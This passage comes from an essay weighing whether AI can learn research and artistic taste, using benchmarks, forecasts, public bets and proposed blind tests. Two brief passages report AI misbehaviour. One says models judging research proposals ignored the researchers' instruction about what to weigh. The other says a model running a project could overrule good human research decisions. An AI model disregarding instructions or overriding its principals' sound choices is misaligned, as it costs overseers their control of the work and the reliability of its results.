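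### Can a model learn taste from its judges?

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations as the score. The team trained models to pick the more-cited paper in each of about 720,000 pairs from the same field and period, given only titles, abstracts and dates. Their best model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, slightly ahead of the much more general GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It did equally well on papers published after the training period. This judgement also carried over to other fields, since versions trained only on computer science improved at judging mathematics and physics.

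Tong and colleagues then used one of these judges to train a model to propose ideas. A panel of three other AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. But nobody carried out the ideas, and the Stanford experiment shows how much that can matter. Citations also favour work that a field is ready to use, so a judge trained on them can underrate ideas like Semmelweis's, which doctors in the 1850s rejected.

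*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' preferences instead. For each of 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety, a model has to pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. Other researchers agree with the recorded preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the rest were close to chance. Guessing would give a score of at least 60% about one time in 25, so with 19 models, luck could explain the best result. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests some real ability.

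Claude Opus 5 was among the models that scored close to chance, although in the preliminary results that Brendan Halstead cites it matched human experts on tests of research taste with verifiable answers. Lee's reading would predict this gap. The models also focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though Baig and colleagues had told them not to. Developers train models to answer the question, so the models may have carried that standard over to a task where it was wrong.

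The experts also struggled, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. The 77% applies only to pairs in which one researcher still felt confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. If experts don't share a standard, a model can't learn one from them. For some questions of taste, it may be better to try both ideas and see which works.

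### Does superintelligence need taste?

A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have good taste by definition, at least in science. But AI might not need taste to reach superintelligence. If most AI research is checkable, AI could speed it up without being able to write a good poem, and the resulting systems might then find a way to learn taste.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a case that success on checkable problems carries over to matters of taste. It says that breakthroughs are rare and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On a test of making AI training code run faster, Claude went from a threefold speedup in May 2025 to a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

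Claude has also done well on a research problem with a clear score, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who built the agents, conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

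How much this speeds up research as a whole depends on the work that remains. Suppose choosing directions takes a share t of researchers' time and stays at human speed, while AI makes everything else s times faster. By a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law, the overall speedup is:

1 ÷ (t + (1 − t)/s)

| Share of time spent choosing directions | Other work 10 times faster | Other work instantaneous |
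|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| **50%** | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| **95%** | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |

Anthropic puts choosing a research direction at a single-digit percentage of the work, as in the top row. The bottom row resembles the physicist Daniel Harlow's account of his own research. AI research is probably much closer to the top row, because researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model's results. But the share of time spent choosing a direction can understate the choice's importance, because if researchers choose badly, AI will only help them finish the wrong experiments sooner.

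A company with enough chips could partly make up for poor taste by trying more ideas. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that nobody can reliably tell in advance which ideas will succeed, so breakthroughs come from varied groups that keep pursuing several. For decades most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, while a few dissenters kept working on the idea, later proved right, that bacteria caused them. A team of AI agents with different methods might have kept the ambitious hypotheses that Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped. But such a team would be hard to assemble from today's models because their answers are so alike. A company also can't try every idea when testing just one means training a full-sized model.

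Direct evidence on AI's taste in AI research is mixed. Anthropic showed Claude models the work leading up to 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model in charge of a project wouldn't know which kind of moment it was in, so overruling good decisions could undo much of what it gained by correcting bad ones.

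The companies still leave these decisions to people. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's agents were doing more at every stage of research but were still rarely used for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

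If choosing research directions is the bottleneck, the sceptics' doubts about genius are also a reason to expect superintelligence later. Epoch AI points out that forecasters extrapolate from trends that rely heavily on what is easy to measure, rather than on how close AI is to doing AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder could therefore be right, with AI replacing a company's programmers in 2028, and the company could still wait years for an idea as useful as the transformer.

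## What evidence would show which side is right?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since brought their dates forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

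The main reason for the change was a METR report estimating that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. The group's own model had put the chance of an acceleration that large below 4%. Outsiders can't check the report's most important evidence because Anthropic redacted it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But anyone can check the forecast at the end of 2027, and few other claims in this debate have a deadline that close.

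### By 2027, 2028 and 2030

| By the end of | What the fast forecasts imply | How much a miss would count |
|---|---|---|
| **2027** | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Moderately, since the group says only that this is likely |
| **2028** | The same, almost certainly, and probably AI that beats experts at virtually everything | Heavily |
| **2030** | Superintelligence, even at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* | Almost decisively |

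The last row comes from Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they estimated that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

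A company might reach the first milestone without announcing it, or announce it without having reached it, so outsiders need public signs. One is Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, on which the best model would reach 188 in November 2027 at the old pace and 202 at twice that pace. Another is the length of real tasks that AI completes inside the companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares OpenAI's data on its own work with the forecasts. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's benchmark trend implied. If that gap is still widening at the end of 2027, the benchmarks will have been a poor guide to research.

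The group's assumption that nobody deliberately slows development is fair, but the forecasters should say now what would count as a slowdown. A law halting large training runs would count, but a company holding back one model for two months shouldn't excuse a forecast that is three years off.

### What each doubt rules out

A single machine-made theory as good as general relativity would refute the claim that no machine will ever match human genius. No number of failures could prove the claim, but a long run of them by increasingly capable systems would make it more believable.

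The claim that present methods can't produce transformational creativity can be tested only if its defenders say which systems it covers. Franceschelli and Musolesi name some achievements that would show such creativity, including a new programming paradigm. But they make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from the human pattern, and that exception might cover all the leading models. If one of those models invented a new programming paradigm, a defender of the claim could call it an exception.

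Other versions are harder to disprove because they rule out less. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, describes AI's capacity for paradigm shifts as unproven. This would be false if a machine had already produced one, but it doesn't predict whether one will. Nothing a machine produces, now or later, could disprove the view that a machine's product would not count as art or discovery.

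The claim that AI merely recombines what it has read can also become impossible to disprove. General relativity combined Maxwell's idea of a field with geometry that mathematicians had already worked out, so even Einstein's work can look like recombination in hindsight. The claim can be tested only if its defenders say beforehand what would be too new to count as recombination.

Some of Gary Marcus's predictions for 2029, listed in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, are easy to check. For example, he expects driverless taxis to operate in fewer than half of the world's cities with over 100,000 people, which can be checked by counting the cities. His prediction that "pure" language models will still make stupid errors is harder to disprove, because a single such error would confirm it and a system that avoided errors by using other tools would not count as pure.

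### How much one event should change your mind

Suppose someone is undecided between two hypotheses. One is that AI only recombines ideas within known frameworks, and the other is that AI has no such limit. Bayes' rule shows how an event should change the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the event if there is no limit ÷ probability of the event if there is a limit)

The probabilities in this table are invented. Each row starts from even odds and covers one year.

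| What happens | Probability with a limit | Probability without a limit | Ratio | New belief that there is no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI proves a famous conjecture** | 30% | 60% | 2 | 67% |
| **AI proves none** | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | 36% |
| **AI finds a new physical theory, and experiments confirm it** | 0.1% | 5% | 50 | 98% |
| **AI finds no such theory** | 99.9% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% |

The new theory is unlikely on either hypothesis, but the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A machine that can only recombine existing ideas could still prove a famous conjecture, because the proof may need only known tools in an unfamiliar order, but it could not discover a new physical principle. The remaining 0.1% allows for mistakes, such as hidden human help or a principle that turns out to be old.

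A single new theory would be strong evidence for the optimists, but the lack of one is very weak evidence for the sceptics. Ten years without one would lower the belief only from 50% to 38%.

These numbers are open to challenge. Before November, someone who thought that the Riemann hypothesis needed new mathematics might have given an AI proof a 5% chance if AI has a limit. The ratio would then be 12, and the proof would raise the belief to 92%. If specialists now find that every ingredient was already known, that person was wrong about what the problem required and would have to lower the ratio again. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg, quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, said the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture did not change his view of what AI can do, which implies a ratio close to 1.

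Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that traders in one prediction market raised the probability that someone will settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to over 50% in about a week. To justify that change, the week's news would have to be at least 19 times as likely if someone will settle the problem by then as if nobody will. Mowshowitz calls the change an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

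The same rule applies to missed dates. Suppose that, on the fast view, the Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 90% by the end of 2028 and 98% by the end of 2030. On the slow view, the chances are 5%, 10% and 20%. If it doesn't arrive, someone who began at even odds between the two views should give the fast view a probability of about 30% after 2027, 10% after 2028 and 2% after 2030.

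### Have the sceptics moved the goalposts?

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes a common complaint that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, people decide the test was inadequate and invent a harder one. It also offers a kinder explanation, that people learn more about intelligence from seeing how a machine passed. What sceptics said before each success would show which explanation is right.

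In 1968 the International Master David Levy made a clear sceptical prediction about chess, betting that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7, as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* recounts. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a more ambitious claim in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, speculating that a program able to beat anyone would need general intelligence, and might tire of chess and ask to talk about poetry (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). When Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he now realised that chess did not require thought. He changed his standard because his theory of chess had failed, which he openly acknowledged.

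In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, according to the Deccan Herald, but it took nineteen. Go programmers of the time said that brute-force search would be useless and that a program would have to recognise subtle patterns. They were largely right, since AlphaGo relied on learned judgement as well as search, but they badly underestimated how soon a machine could learn that judgement.

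The case of olympiad mathematics is better documented. Two forecasters known for expecting slow progress had bet that no more than one of a list of milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, would occur by the end of 2025. One of them later admitted, in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that he hadn't noticed that past trends already suggested they would lose. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Days later, the mathematician Daniel Litt warned that high-quality research, which takes months or years, is a different matter (quoted in Willison, 2025). Litt had set this standard four months earlier, so he did not invent it in response to the result.

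In March 2025 Daniel Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, that by 2030 no AI could write a number theory paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Under the terms given in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI would have to work without mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would judge the result. Litt stood to lose $750 or win $250. In February 2026 he wrote that he expected to lose (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026), and in August he conceded, more than three years early.

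No AI had met the terms when he gave up, but he expected one to do so very soon. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he explains that he had assumed a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, models do excellent work in a fairly small part of mathematics, partly by using vast knowledge in place of skills that a human would need. Litt kept to his standard. The trouble was that it measured something narrower than he had intended. (He also lost $200 to Matt Schwartz, who had bet at even odds in December 2024 that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026.)

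Reactions to the Riemann proof are more mixed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, compares it to Deep Blue's victory, an amazing result that didn't carry over to much else. He also notes that he predicted in 2024 that methods with a checker would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. That prediction has held up so far.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should ideally be something humans can share and understand. The wish for understanding is old, as Thurston's 1994 essay shows. But De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians widely regard formal proofs as the gold standard, and the article's introduction calls their definition of proof radical and new. A critic can fairly say that the machine has given mathematicians less than they wanted, but denying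 that it has proved the theorem means changing the standard of proof after the machine has met it.

### Have the forecasters moved theirs?

Forecasters of fast progress have a longer record of missed dates. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty. Boys Who Cried AI, a list of failed predictions, includes both. The chess prediction came true 29 years late. If being wrong about Go is a reason to dismiss the sceptics, Simon's missed dates are just as good a reason to dismiss the optimists.

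A missed date counts against a forecast, but it may settle nothing if the milestone is redefined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a survey two decades ago found more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in a language model, people largely agreed about what the model could do but not about whether this was general intelligence. A company head who promised AGI by 2027 can therefore probably find a definition that some product meets. Altman's claim that the singularity had arrived in July 2026 is hard to test for the same reason. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) proposed a remedy when they challenged Elon Musk to bet on his AGI forecast or admit that it was an off-the-cuff hunch.

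The AI Futures Project has handled this better. It has moved its dates several times, both earlier and later, but it published them with definitions and reasons. When it switched its focus from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher in November, it also gave its earlier forecast for the new milestone, so readers could see how far the date had moved.

### A bet on Pulitzers and Nobels

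The existing wager closest to the question of genius will end in December 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight. The easier ones include following the plot of a new film and writing a short biography without inventing facts. Three would need something like genius: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of these three, since there are only seven other tasks.

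Marcus will donate $2,000 if he loses, and Brundage will donate $20,000 if he does. At those odds, Brundage's side is attractive only to someone at least 91% sure of winning. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

The terms allow about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task. A panel acceptable to both men will decide, with as much time and advice as it wants. But the terms don't define a Pulitzer-calibre book or require the judges to read it without knowing who wrote it. They also leave "little or no human involvement" vague, and a good editor could transform a novel in ten weeks.

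Manifold's forecasting question *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* shows how to credit proofs more precisely. Since March 2026, its rules have allowed the organiser to classify a proof as a human–AI collaboration if it depends on human work less than three months old. The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows why such a rule is useful, though it would be hard to enforce if the AI's developers had only heard rumours of the human work.

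### A test for new theories

The Einstein test asks for a theory that physicists already have. To find out whether AI can produce one that they need, researchers could run a competition between machines and people:

1. In a chosen field, ten AI systems and ten human teams each submit one theory or research programme, with predictions that differ from the accepted view.
2. Everyone keeps a log of prompts, failed attempts, costs and human decisions, and the organisers seal it.
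3. Independent researchers read the proposals without names, and each chooses one to work on for a year, at the organisers' expense.
4. After one, five and ten years, the organisers count the confirmed predictions and the independent groups still using each idea.

In the third step, researchers would have to spend their own time because ratings take little effort, and in the Stanford experiment ratings of ideas predicted the results poorly. The competitors would also have to choose their own questions. Kevin Buzzard, quoted in Red Sky Alliance's *Solving an Old Math Problem*, says that machines are "abysmal" at this and that the questions they produce are boring, obviously true or obviously false. If independent researchers chose the machines' programmes as often as the human ones and were still working on them five years later, his objection would no longer hold.

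The limit of one entry matters because publishing only successes can hide many failures. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems and said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had tried. Its success rate was 100% if it tried only those ten, but if it tried 500, the rate was 2% and the whole exercise may have cost $1 million. Machines should be free to produce a million drafts as long as they choose the one to submit, because when a person chooses, the result partly reflects that person's taste.

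### A test for full-length art

The blind studies have mostly used short pieces, but a trial with whole novels would be affordable. The novels should all be new, so that no judge has read them and no machine was trained on them, and the human authors should keep the same kind of log as the machines' operators. Judges would also need to rate each book's quality and originality, not just choose between two books, because a test of genius depends on the best works, not the average.

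Suppose the quality of human novels follows a bell curve, and one in 10,000 is great. Suppose machine novels are equally good on average but vary half as much, which is plausible given how alike AI outputs tend to be. Comparing averages would show no difference, but only about one machine novel in 190 would rank in the top tenth of human novels, and only one in 20 trillion would be great. Counting how many machine novels reach the human top tenth would reveal the difference with a few hundred books.

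Testing AI by looking for great novels would be impractical. Even if AI wrote them as often as people do, 1,000 of its novels would have only about a 10% chance of including a great one. For a 95% chance, judges would have to read about 30,000, which would take one person 120 years of full-time reading at eight hours a book. A few years without an AI masterpiece would therefore be weak evidence that AI can't match people, just as a year without a human masterpiece is weak evidence that people can't write one.

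Literary reputations are rare, and they also take a long time to form. Comparing the machine's novels with human novels from the same year helps with this problem too, because if critics take decades to recognise great work, the delay should affect both groups about equally. The comparison works only while readers don't know which books are the machine's. The organisers could publish everything under pseudonyms, tell readers that some of the authors are machines, and reveal which ones after ten years. A new panel would then read the books and look for later writers who had borrowed from them.

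The organisers should also test the judges by mixing in novels from other countries and earlier decades, some forgotten and some still admired, and checking whether the panel can tell which are which without names or reputations. If it can't, its verdict on the machines would be weak evidence. A trial that began in 2027 could produce results on quality by about 2029, but not on influence until the late 2030s, long after the dates the AI Futures Project predicted have passed.
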